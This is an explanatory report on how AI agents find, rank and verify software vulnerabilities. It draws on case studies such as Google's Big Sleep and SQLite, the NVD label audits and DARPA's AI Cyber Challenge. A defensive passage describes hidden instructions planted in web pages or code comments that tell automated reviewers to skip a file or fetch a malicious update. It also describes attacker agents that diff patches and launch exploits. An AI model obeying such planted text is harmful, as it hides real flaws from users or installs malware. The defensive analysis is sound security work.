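Severity is the CVSS score times ten. The asset value is 100 for a machine that faces the internet and holds customer data, and 25 for an internal one with nothing sensitive. The threat value is 100 if attackers relevant to the organisation are using the flaw, 75 if a demonstration exists, and 25 if an attack is only theoretical. Teams can change the weights.

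Czarniak also recommends entering the EPSS percentage directly into the threat value, but taking this literally would be a mistake. A flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation would add only two points to the score, even though that chance is more than 20 times Google's average rate. The flaw's rank among all scored CVEs would be a better input.

Sources disagree about whether the extra disclosures have led to more attacks. In July, The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that KEV showed no rise in exploited flaws. This may be partly because suppliers now find many flaws in their own products before attackers do. For example, Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities disclosed in July. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) cited an insurer's figures showing that disclosures grew by 36% in the second quarter and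 additions to KEV by 10%. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose more sharply, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

### Spotting security fixes that have no advisory

Matching and ranking both start from a published notice, but a fix can become public before the notice does. Google's record for the SQLite flaw gives 27 June 2025 as the date it became public, but the record did not appear until 15 July. A team that relied on CVE records would not have known about the flaw for those 18 days. Some fixes never get a CVE number, as may have happened with the three that Malcolm traced.

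To catch such fixes, an agent can follow the commits of every library the team's software includes. For each commit, it reads the message, the changed lines and the function around them, then checks whether the old code let an outsider do something the new code prevents. A new length check or permission test is a strong sign of a security fix, even if the commit message is only "clean up parser". A commit that only renames variables is almost certainly not a security fix.

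*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with a plain prompt, a model with augmented data, and an agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. The model with augmented data did best overall, while the agent had the lowest false-alarm rate. Older specialised detectors were about as accurate but raised far more false alarms.

The false-alarm rate matters more than accuracy here because security fixes are rare. Suppose a library receives 300 commits in a month and three of them fix vulnerabilities. A detector that never flags a commit is 99% accurate but finds none of the fixes. One that finds two of the three produces about 30 false alarms if it wrongly flags 10% of the other commits, and about six if it wrongly flags 2%.

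A false alarm also wastes less effort in this procedure than in a search of the team's own code. The team usually responds to a suspected library fix by installing the new version, which it would have done eventually anyway. It doesn't have to prove that the flaw is real or write to a maintainer. If the update would be disruptive, the agent can first run the commit's tests against the old version, with a memory-error detector on, and see whether they fail. A confirmed fix can then be the starting point for a search for variants of the flaw in the team's own code.

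### Searching for an unknown flaw from traces of an attack

A zero-day usually has no advisory or fix to notice. Google saw attackers exploit an average of 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, including 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Attackers sometimes leave traces, such as a crash log or a malicious file, that show they have an exploit but not which vulnerability it uses.

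An agent can use such a trace to narrow its search. Suppose a hosting company tells the gallery team that some of its customers' servers crash whenever one account uploads photographs. The crashes began with version 3.2, and servers still on 3.1 are fine. The report doesn't identify a flaw, but it points to upload-handling code that changed between those releases. The agent compares the two versions, sees that 3.2 introduced `read_keywords`, and finds the missing length check.

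The agent still has to show that the flaw it found is the one in the report. If it is, the uploaded photographs should contain keywords longer than 256 bytes. If none do, the agent has found a real vulnerability, but not the one behind the crashes. It should report this vulnerability and keep looking for the other. Without this check, a team could repair one flaw and wrongly believe it had stopped the attack.

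### CVE-2025-6965 and the claim of a first

Google reported a search of this kind in July 2025. Sandra Joyce, who runs its threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google believed it was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability "in the wild" (Joyce, 2025).

Google's analysts had intelligence that attackers knew of a flaw and intended to use it soon. Joyce doesn't describe the evidence or name the attackers. The flaw turned out to be in SQLite, and Joyce says only the attackers knew about it.

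Joyce describes Big Sleep's part indirectly, by saying that a person in its place would have had to study two versions of some open-source code and find the vulnerability by eye. The agent presumably received both versions and compared them. That would help if the analysts knew, for example, that the attack worked on only one version, because the cause would then lie in the lines that differ. Joyce doesn't say whether the clue was of that kind.

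The search led to a bug in how SQLite handles queries that calculate aggregates such as sums and counts. A query could contain more of these calculations than there were columns available, which could corrupt memory. Google classified the bug as CWE-197, numeric truncation, in which a program stores a number in a space too small for it and loses part of the value. SQLite 3.50.2 fixed it.

The CVE record lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Joyce writes that Google found the flaw through its threat intelligence and Big Sleep together, and names no analyst. Both accounts can be accurate, because an analyst may have chosen the target and directed the search while the agent read the code. But the record is better evidence of who was in charge, and it doesn't support the idea that the agent worked alone. Neither account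 specifies who did each step.

The record is milder than Joyce's version in two other ways. Joyce calls the flaw critical, while Google's entry rates it high, with a CVSS score of 7.2, and notes that an attack would be complex. CISA's assessment, dated April 2026, lists only a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited) and no active attacks. That is consistent with Google having stopped the attack in time, but also with the attackers never having been close to using the flaw, and outsiders can't tell which happened without the intelligence that Google kept private.

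In May 2026, Google reported another case, in which an attacker planned to use a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. Google said its "proactive counter discovery" may have prevented a large attack.

### The same fix in Android

A second vulnerability number, CVE-2025-48595, appeared in Android's June 2026 bulletin, a year after the SQLite fix. The Hacker News (2026) described the flaw as an integer overflow in Android's Framework component. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) noted that it might be under limited, targeted exploitation and that CISA had added it to KEV on 2 June.

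GrapheneOS (2026), which makes a hardened version of Android, objected to news reports that called this a new zero-day. It said that SQLite 3.44.5, released on 24 July 2025, already contained the fix, and that Google had told phone makers about the flaw in September 2025. *Android Framework CVE-2025-48595* (Halting Problems, 2026), published on an anonymous site, also found that Android's public code changes for this bug brought in SQLite 3.44.5.

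The link to Big Sleep comes from a post collected by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Its writer looked up the SQLite commit that GrapheneOS had pointed to and found that it was the fix for CVE-2025-6965. The writer presents the connection between that CVE and the Android one as a guess, and gets the Android number wrong. Both records concern numeric values that don't fit in the space reserved for them, but they use different CWE classes, and the SQLite record doesn't mention Android. The two CVEs probably refer to the same flaw, or to very similar ones, but Google's record doesn't confirm it.

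If they are the same, Google's claim needs qualifying. The bulletin gives no date for the exploitation, so it could refer to the attack that Google's analysts noticed in 2025. Attackers could also have used the flaw on phones whose makers were slow to install the fix. In that case, Google would have protected people who updated SQLite promptly, while many Android users waited about ten months after the release of version 3.44.5 for the fix.

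The case would also show two ways automatic matching could go wrong. The CVE record lists every SQLite version below 3.50.2 as affected, so a simple version comparison would flag 3.44.5 as vulnerable even though it contains the fix. A team that searched KEV for the SQLite CVE number would miss the entry, which is listed under the Android number, and might leave the flaw at the bottom of its list even though attackers had used it.

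### How public clues help attackers

A vulnerability's description or fix narrows the search for attackers as well as defenders. In an early measurement, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 agent was given 15 known vulnerabilities in test environments. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. The gap is probably smaller today, because newer models can find flaws without a description, as the searches with Claude showed. But a description still saves an attacker the work of locating the flaw.

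Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare a program's code before and after a fix, and the changed lines tend to point directly to the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw that has a fix an n-day. An agent looking for an n-day only has to read the maintainer's notes and the changes between the two versions, whereas a search for a zero-day may cover the whole program.

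Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. It compared popular web applications before and after their patches to look for the flaw each patch fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it against websites. Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate both steps without human involvement.

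Attackers can also exploit flaws found by defenders' own agents soon after those flaws are disclosed. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a command-injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven.

It is unclear how much of the overall rise in attacks comes from AI. Google thinks most of the growth is in n-days and says language models may make patches easier to analyse. Rapid7, a security company, found that AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

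Measurements of how long defenders have vary widely. Rapid7's come from that same report, and those of another company, VulnCheck, come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data from the company's own network of servers, and Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (2026) uses the KEV catalogue.

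| Source | Flaws counted | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 first seen exploited in 2025 | 29% on or before the day of publication |
| CrowdSec | 332 tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| Rapid7 | 43 high or critical, third quarter of 2026 | Three days on average, 71% within a week |
| Heaton | 1,732 in KEV | Median 242 days, 25% within a week, 45% after more than a year |

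Heaton's times are so much longer partly because he measured to the date CISA listed each flaw, which may be long after the first attack. CISA set up KEV in 2021, so a flaw attackers first used in 2017 appears to have taken at least four years to be exploited. The figures still support his main point, that attackers keep using old flaws. Counts of newly exploited flaws, like Rapid7's, have the opposite bias, because they can't include flaws that attackers will first use later.

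Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can pull a mean below zero, so the figure doesn't by itself show that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists, as Czarniak concludes. In VulnCheck's data, about 70% of exploited flaws had no recorded exploitation until after the day their CVE record was published. Some of the remaining 29% weren't zero-days either, because the supplier had published an advisory before the CVE record came out.

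A week is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for a flaw that attackers choose to exploit, and a monthly update cycle is too slow. Most organisations are even slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

### The bundled library, from advisory to update

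The gallery's copy of the archive library sits in a folder called `unpack`, with no version number. Suppose the advisory covers all versions before 2.4. The agent compares the folder with the library's public releases and finds that it matches 2.3, except for one function that a gallery developer changed to handle long file names. It then checks the code that the fix changed and finds the old lines, so the copy is vulnerable.

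Next, the agent checks whether an outsider can reach the faulty code. According to the advisory, the flaw is in the function that reads an archive's file list. The gallery calls this function whenever someone uploads an album, and anyone can open an account, so an outsider can reach the code within a few minutes.

The flaw isn't in KEV, but it has a CVSS score of 8.0 and a public demonstration exists. For a server that faces the internet and holds private photographs, Czarniak's formula gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 86. For the team's internal test server, which holds only sample pictures, the asset value drops from 100 to 25 and the score to 56. The team should therefore update the public server that day. If testing the new version takes longer, it can turn off album uploads in the meantime and still let people upload single photographs.

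If the developers replace the folder with version 2.4, they lose the change for long file names, and somebody may later restore the old file to get it back, which would also bring back the flaw. The agent should move the change into the new version, then run the gallery's tests and the library's own test for the flaw. It should also search the rest of the project for other copies of the library, because the advisory applies to each of them. If the tool that imports albums from other websites includes its own copy of 2.3, updating the first folder leaves that copy vulnerable.

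Updating doesn't show whether someone has already used the flaw. If the advisory came out three weeks earlier, attackers have had ample time to use it, so the team should search its upload logs from at least that date for archives like those the advisory describes.

Other people who run the gallery may not know that it contains the library. The team should publish its own advisory under the library's CVE number, naming the gallery versions that include the faulty copy.

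## Checking advisories and intelligence reports before relying on them

The plan for updating the gallery's archive library assumed that the advisory was right about the affected versions, the fix and the public demonstration. Such details are often unreliable. The security blogger Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, lists slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common problems with vulnerability databases. Attackers can also publish false information on purpose. Each fault looks different in an agent's output:

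| Fault | Example | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A record has no version range | No known vulnerabilities, because the search matched nothing |
| Late | The database adds a record two weeks after the advisory | An answer that was correct two weeks ago |
| Wrong | A record has the wrong weakness class | A confident explanation of the wrong mistake |
| Hostile | A web page falsely claims that version 2.3 is safe | A dismissal with a source to support it |

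Missing and late data are especially hard to notice, because the output looks like an ordinary clean result.

### Records without versions, scores or labels

Many tools read CVE records through the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Its analysts used to try to enrich every record, which means adding details such as severity scores, lists of affected products and CWE labels. They began to fall behind in early 2024. By the end of 2025, about 27,000 records were waiting, according to a government evaluation cited by Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*

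In April, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. It now enriches those that meet its priority criteria and lists the rest as lowest priority, with no scheduled date. It also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. That backlog contains no flaws from the KEV catalogue, since NIST has always handled those first.

NIST staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVE records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reported more than 67,000 new CVEs by 18 September and a forecast of about 96,000 for the year. At its 2025 pace, NIST would enrich fewer than half of the forecast total.

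NIST also no longer routinely reanalyses records that change after it has enriched them. It reanalyses a record only if it learns of a change that materially affects the details it added, so some of those details may be out of date.

Suppose the gallery's agent searches the database for flaws affecting version 2.3 of the archive library, and the library has nine CVE records. Two have version ranges that include 2.3, four have ranges that don't, and three have no range because nobody has enriched them. A simple filter returns two records and drops the other seven. The agent should report that two records apply, four don't and three are unknown. It can then look for the missing versions in the original CVE record, the supplier's advisory or the fixing commit. If no record links to the commit, the agent can search the project's history, as BUGSTONE-E2E did.

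Filtering by weakness class causes the same problem. An agent that collects past fixes labelled CWE-78 will skip fixes for command-injection flaws that have no label yet. Missing severity scores can also distort a ranking. If the harness treats a blank as zero, the archive library's score under Czarniak's formula falls from 86 to 70.

Publication dates are unreliable too. MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication timestamps in 87% of its recent CVE records and plans to retire the system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An agent that asks only for records published since its last check would miss new records with older dates. It can avoid this by comparing the full list of CVE numbers with those it has already seen, and recording when it first saw each one.

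### An audit of 15,556 weakness labels

Nong and colleagues audited the NVD's CWE labels in August 2026, using open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026 whose fixes were public. They built a tool called CWEAgent, in which a model first reads the advisory, the fix and the code without considering the existing label. It describes the flaw under eight headings, including its root cause, the conditions that trigger it and the security rule it breaks. The tool then compares this description with 842 CWE entries described under the same headings and picks the closest. If the evidence is inconclusive, it looks for more, for up to three rounds.

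When the result differs from the NVD's label, a second model from a different company decides whether the NVD's label is wrong. This step is needed because both labels can be reasonable. For example, a heap-based buffer overflow is also an out-of-bounds write.

| Verdict on the NVD's label | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as CWEAgent chose | 7,732 | 49.7% |
| Different class, but the two overlap | 3,890 | 25.0% |
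| Different class, but defensible | 990 | 6.4% |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 564 | 3.6% |
| NVD right, CWEAgent wrong | 2,380 | 15.3% |

Two of the researchers checked the 564 inconsistent labels by hand and confirmed that 434 of them, or 2.8% of all labels, were wrong. The true number is probably higher, because the second model missed 16% of the wrong labels it was given in a separate test, and in the audit it did not check any wrong label that the first model had also chosen.

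CWEAgent could choose only classes that MITRE allows for direct labelling, so it could never match a broad label such as CWE-20, improper input validation. The 49.7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that half the labels are bad. More than 16% of the CVEs had a label that MITRE discourages or prohibits. These labels are rarely false, but they give an agent little idea of what to look for.

NVD labels are public, so the models might have seen the answers in training. To reduce this risk, Nong and colleagues built the reference descriptions from MITRE's catalogue rather than from labelled CVEs. They used the version of each CVE record from before anyone added a label. They also used archived copies of web pages from before the labelling or the model's training cutoff, and used live pages only when they found no suitable archived copy.

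In an accuracy test on 100 CVEs, CWEAgent chose the right class for 85. Nineteen of the 100 became public after the first model's training data ended, but the paper gives no separate score for them, so leakage from the training data is possible. Leakage would mostly make the tool agree with the NVD, causing it to miss wrong labels rather than flag correct ones. The test was also easier than the audit, because it included only CVEs whose labels two researchers agreed were clearly right.

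The most common error, found in 23% of the confirmed cases, was labelling a flaw by its consequence. In CVE-2026-26014, a program could reuse a nonce with the same key, as the gallery does when it restarts its counter. The NVD labelled this CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information) instead of CWE-323 (nonce reuse). An agent searching for past cases of nonce reuse by label would therefore miss it.

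Another 21% named the right family but the wrong specific type. For example, the NVD labelled a flaw in the text editor Vim as a write past the end of a buffer. The description mentioned only an overflow, but AddressSanitizer's output and the fix both showed that the flaw was a read. A further 20% named the wrong kind of injection. In one case, a program ran text from a log file as Python code, but the label was for injection into database queries.

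A list of standard corrections wouldn't help much, because the 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels. Severity doesn't help find the wrong labels either, since critical flaws were mislabeled about as often as medium ones.

The organisation that assigned the CVE number is a better guide to how specific a label is. Labels matched CWEAgent's choice for 84% of CVEs from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, and 39% of those from Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux. Part of the gap may exist because WordPress plugins often have cross-site scripting flaws, which are easy to label. None of Wordfence's 79 labels was inconsistent with the evidence, but only about three would have been at the average rate.

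The newest label isn't always the best one. CVE-2024-42477 had the right label when it was published, but three days later the NVD added an incorrect memory-leak label.

### When sources contradict each other

An agent also has to combine reports that disagree. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied how 15 models handled this, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several trained specially for security. The study turned questions from four existing benchmarks and real threat reports into scenarios covering four jobs: putting an alert in context, identifying the attacker, predicting what will happen next and recommending a response.

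The team scored each answer against a reference text and checked samples by hand to decide which scores counted as failures. Four models then sorted the failures into types, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed or a model changed its answer. Some tasks measured how many words an answer shared with the reference, so a correct answer in different words could score badly. The comparisons between failure types are therefore more useful than the exact failure rates.

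The study found three types of failure, which can occur together:

- **Contradictory knowledge** affected 36% of cases for general-purpose models and 26% for specialised ones. A model might repeat an old advisory's recommendation after a newer report had shown that it didn't work.
- **Constrained generalisation** affected 34% and 31%. Faced with a new threat, a model fell back on familiar patterns.
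- **Spurious correlation** affected 20% and 12%. In one case, a Microsoft bulletin listed many CVEs and a separate report mentioned attacks on one of them. GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all of them in the same campaign.

Meng and colleagues tried two sets of fixes. The first changed what the model received, for example by sorting evidence by date, grouping it by source and removing near-identical reports. The second changed how the model had to reason. It had to quote evidence for each claim, describe disagreements between sources and decline to answer if the evidence was too weak. These are the failure rates for general-purpose models:

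| Failure | Before | Better evidence | Reasoning rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new reports conflict | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Sources disagree about an attack | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Incidental details treated as causes | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Threat unlike earlier ones | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Better evidence worked best on contradictions, while the reasoning rules worked best on the other two problems. The team designed the fixes after studying these failures, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

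They also tested a consistency check. The harness changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the victim's industry, and asks the question again:

consistency = altered versions that give the same answer / all altered versions

If six of ten altered versions produce the original answer, the consistency is 0.6. The harness flags the answer if its consistency is below a chosen threshold. The study also treated dates as details that shouldn't affect the answer. That is reasonable for identifying an attacker, but whether a software version has a known flaw can depend on the date, so an agent checking advisories should leave dates unchanged.

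### False advisories, fake demonstrations and hidden instructions

Anyone can publish a page that looks like an advisory. A false claim that a version is safe can lead an agent to dismiss a real flaw, and a false warning can direct a team to malware disguised as an update. If other sites copy the claim, an agent that only counts pages will mistake the copies for independent sources.

Fake proof-of-concept repositories are another risk, because their code may contain malware or report every program as vulnerable. An agent that runs the malware exposes everything it has access to. A fake can do harm even if nobody runs it, since an empty repository with a convincing title could add 20 points to a flaw's score under Czarniak's formula.

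Hidden instructions can work because the user's request, the harness's rules and a retrieved page all reach the language model as text, so the model may treat a sentence in the page as a request from its user. The sentence could be in a part of the page that people don't see, or in a code comment telling automated reviewers to skip a file because someone has supposedly already audited it. If an agent obeys the comment, its report looks the same as if it had checked the file and found nothing.

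Telling the model to ignore instructions in a page it reads helps, but it may still follow one. A safer design gives the page to a model with no tools, which only fills in a form with the CVE number, product, versions, dates and commit identifier. The harness checks the format of each entry and passes only the form to the agent that can run programs. The form has no field for free text, so an instruction can't get through, but the agent still has to check separately for false entries such as a wrong version number.

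Meng and colleagues measured the effect of a related trick, in which attackers deliberately reuse internet addresses or other traces linked to earlier incidents. It misled general-purpose models in 2.8% of cases, and in 0.7% after the fixes, which made the model first check whether a trace was distinctive. These rates depend on how often the trick appeared in the data, so they don't show how often it would work if an attacker tried it. GPT-5 had the best F1 score of the 15 models at recognising evidence planted to blame someone else, at 0.68, and the consistency check raised it to 0.77. The weakest specialised model scored 0.29.

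### Checking the archive library's advisory

The gallery's agent can check the archive library's advisory by splitting it, and any reports about the same flaw, into separate claims. It notes where and when it found each claim, then compares it with the library's code and release history. Suppose it finds the following:

| Claim | What the agent checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All versions before 2.4 are vulnerable | When the faulty lines entered the code | Only versions 1.8 to 2.3 contain them |
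| Version 2.4 fixes the flaw | Whether 2.4 includes the fixing commit | It does |
| The weakness is CWE-20 | What the commit changed | It added a length check before a write, so CWE-787 is more accurate |
| A public demonstration exists | Where two news sites found it | Both link to one repository, which has a compiled program but no source code |
| The flaw became public three weeks ago | When the fix became public | Five weeks ago |

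The gallery's copy came from 2.3 and is still vulnerable. The agent can tell from the corrected label that it should look for other unchecked writes, which it would not have learned from CWE-20.

The two news sites count as one source for the demonstration because they rely on the same repository. The NVD and the CVE record often count as one source too, since the NVD starts from that record. The agent checks the flaw without running the compiled program. It runs the library's own test for the fix on a copy of 2.3 with AddressSanitizer, which reports a write past the end of a buffer. This confirms the flaw but not the public demonstration, so the threat value drops to 25 and the score from 86 to 66. The team should still update the public server that day because the flaw is real.

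Suppose one of the news pages also contains an invisible sentence telling automated tools to install an urgent update from another site. The agent should record the sentence as a reason to distrust the page and get the update only from the library's official release page.

Attackers could have studied the fix for five weeks before the advisory came out, so the team should search its upload logs from the date the fix became public. The date stored in a commit comes from the developer's computer and can be wrong, so the agent should use the date the fix appeared in the public repository, if it can establish that.

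If the library were closed source, the agent would have no fixing commit to read. It would have to compare the supplier's advisory with an independent tester's findings and mark any claim that only one of them supports as unconfirmed. Nong and colleagues audited only open-source flaws with public fixes, so the rate of wrong labels may differ in closed-source software.

The agent should save the table and repeat the checks whenever one of the sources changes. If the library's maintainers later discover that 2.4 is also vulnerable, the team can see that it installed 2.4 because of the earlier claim, and update the server again.

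## Combining the methods in one search

Each of the gallery's four flaws called for a different method. A team doesn't know in advance which kinds of flaw its software contains, so its harness has to use all four methods, ideally without reading the same code four times.

### Three ways to arrange the work

The simplest design is a single agent whose prompt contains catalogue entries, past fixes, advisories and an instruction to look for anything else. Alternatively, a coordinating agent can divide the work among specialist agents and combine their reports. A staged pipeline first runs fixed checks that need no model, such as comparing version numbers or listing every shell call, and sends a model only the cases those checks can't resolve.

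| Design | Main cost | Where it loses information | Work that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The model processes a growing prompt at every step | Early notes drop out of a long search, and a list of known mistakes can distract from others | A small program, or a flaw spread over several files |
| Coordinator and specialists | Each specialist reads code afresh and writes a report | Reports omit details, and the coordinator may call the wrong specialist | A large program with separable parts |
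| Staged pipeline | People have to build and maintain the checks | Later stages never see what an early stage discards | Thousands of functions or commits, most of them harmless |

Most direct comparisons of single agents with teams of agents come from tasks related to finding vulnerabilities. In *COHORT* (2026), agents proposed ways to protect an emulated network, and the system replayed attacks to see which proposals worked. A single agent succeeded 10.7% of the time, specialised agents 38.6%, and specialised agents with a critic 46.7%. A proposal cost $0.09, $0.22 and $0.47 respectively. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.84, $0.57 and $1.01 for each working proposal. Using specialised agents therefore lowered the cost of a working proposal, but adding the critic raised it, so the critic was worth adding only if the team could make just a few attempts.

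*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared the two designs on diagnosing failed software tests and found a different result. The single agent was about three times as fast and cost half as much. It processed more text overall, but the provider had already processed and cached much of it, and charged less for that part. Practitioners preferred the single agent's report in one scenario and the multi-agent report in the other. The paper concludes that a team of agents is worthwhile only if the specialists' reports preserve the necessary evidence. In the gallery, a specialist might report that file names reach a shell but leave out that the server cleans the names inside archives. The coordinator would then have to read the code again to learn which uploads are dangerous.

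Fixed rules can decide many cases before any model runs. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks access-control attacks on running web applications. Merging its two agents into one did not change the results, but this is weak evidence about whether splitting agents helps, because fixed rules had already decided every incoming request.

A fixed check may add little to a strong agent's findings, however. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports a test by Snyk, which sells a static analyser, on 20 applications with 108 known flaws. Claude Opus 5 found 80 of them when it had to run Snyk's scanner and 81 when it didn't. These were single runs about a month apart, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

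Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 54 describe a single agent and 46 describe several. In overlapping categories, 90 divide the work into ordered stages, 78 include a loop in which the agent revises its work, and only 15 have a coordinator that delegates tasks to other agents. The stages often consist of model calls rather than fixed checks that need little compute. Only 15% of the systems use simple static checkers, and 4% use fuzzers. A quarter draw on vulnerability databases, 23% on code repositories and patch histories, and 12% on threat intelligence, so at most 12 of the 100 could combine all three. The review covers tasks such as intrusion detection as well as bug finding, and it omits work that has appeared only as a preprint. It doesn't show which design finds the most vulnerabilities.

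### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The largest trial of combined designs is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to August 2025. In the final, seven systems searched C and Java projects for flaws and repaired them, running for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include the competition's organisers and members of three finalist teams, among them the winner, analysed the code, logs and results.

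Most of the systems combined fuzzing with a second search, in which agents and static analysers listed suspicious places in the code and agents then tried to produce an input that triggered each suspected flaw. In six of the seven systems, models helped the fuzzers by writing starting inputs in the right format, and in some they worked out how to get past a check where the fuzzer was stuck. Five teams passed the agents' inputs, including failed ones, to the fuzzers, because a fuzzer might turn a near miss into a crash. Three teams also showed the agents which code the fuzzers had not reached.

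The table's spending figures come from that analysis, and the number of flaws found comes from the winning team's own report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which gives a total of 70.

| System | How it searched | Computing | Models | Flaws found | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Many independent bug finders that share inputs | $73,900 | $29,400 | 43 | 393 |
| Buttercup | Fixed workflows, with models where older tools fall short | $18,500 | $21,100 | 28 | 219 |
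| RoboDuck | Agents working through a list of candidates | $20,300 | $11,500 | 34 | 211 |
| FuzzingBrain | 23 separate model strategies and basic fuzzing | $63,200 | $12,200 | 28 | 154 |
| Artiphishell | 53 components under a custom coordinator | $54,900 | $2,900 | 28 | 136 |
| BugBuster | Mainly fuzzing, with models in a supporting role | $38,700 | $1,100 | 41 | 105 |
| Lacrosse | A task distributor for fuzzing and several models | $7,100 | $600 | 1 | 10 |

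BugBuster found almost as many flaws as Atlantis while spending less than 40% as much. It finished sixth because patches earned more points than discoveries, and a fault in its submission code made it lose most of its patch points. It found so many flaws partly because the organisers intended many of those in C to be easy to find and hard to repair.

Nobody has run these systems with individual parts switched off. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran ordinary fuzzers, without any model, on the same projects. With 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each target, over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a valid structure that random changes destroy. The competing systems together found another 22 that the fuzzers missed. Fifteen of these were in challenges that supplied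 a recent code change, which gave the models a place to start, much as a past fix does.

The competition also provides weak evidence against including directed fuzzing, which steers the fuzzer toward a chosen place in the code. Atlantis and BugBuster both used it, but on challenges with a code change, neither found a flaw that every system without directed fuzzing had missed.

Several systems found flaws and then lost them between stages. Five memory overflows in one program differed only by line number, and some systems merged them as duplicates. Another flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid evidence of it. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped scoring partway through. Their totals may understate what their designs could do.

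Zhang and colleagues concluded that reliability accounted for most of the gap in scores, and that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The competition used models from 2025, and the team expects stronger models to allow simpler designs. Anthropic's later success with one agent for each file fits that expectation.

### TitanCA and the order of checks

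TitanCA, a project of Singapore Management University and the government agency GovTech Singapore, is a staged pipeline that examines functions as developers commit them. By March 2026 it had analysed code from over 127,000 GitHub repositories. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TitanCA* that maintainers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the vulnerabilities it found, and that 118 had CVE numbers.

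A function passes through up to four modules:

1. The Matcher compares it with a database of known vulnerable functions. If a model agrees that the resemblance is more than superficial, the system flags the function and skips the other modules.
2. The Filter, a model trained to give reasons for its verdicts, examines functions that matched nothing. It discards those it considers safe.
3. The Inspector stages a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the arguments and a fourth gives the verdict.
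4. The Adapter retrains the models on false alarms from a particular organisation's code. The search of open-source projects doesn't use it.

The team first used one model for the whole job, but it produced too many false alarms to handle. The next design ran the Filter and the Inspector side by side on every function, which wasted money because the Inspector makes several model calls per function. The current design runs the cheap checks first.

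According to its published figures, the Filter flags about 20% of safe functions and over 77% of vulnerable ones. Suppose it receives 1,100 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and flags 77% of the vulnerable ones. It then passes 77 vulnerable functions and 200 safe ones to the Inspector. If each of the four courtroom roles takes one call per function, the Inspector makes 1,108 calls instead of 4,400, but it misses the 23 vulnerable functions that the Filter removed.

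The team accepts such losses because developers stop reading a tool's reports if it raises too many false alarms. The team therefore judges its results by F0.3, a variant of the F1 score that gives precision much more weight than recall. A tool with 80% precision and 40% recall has an F0.3 of 0.74, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall has an F0.3 of 0.42, although both have an F1 of 0.53. For a program that holds private photographs, a team might reasonably prefer higher recall.

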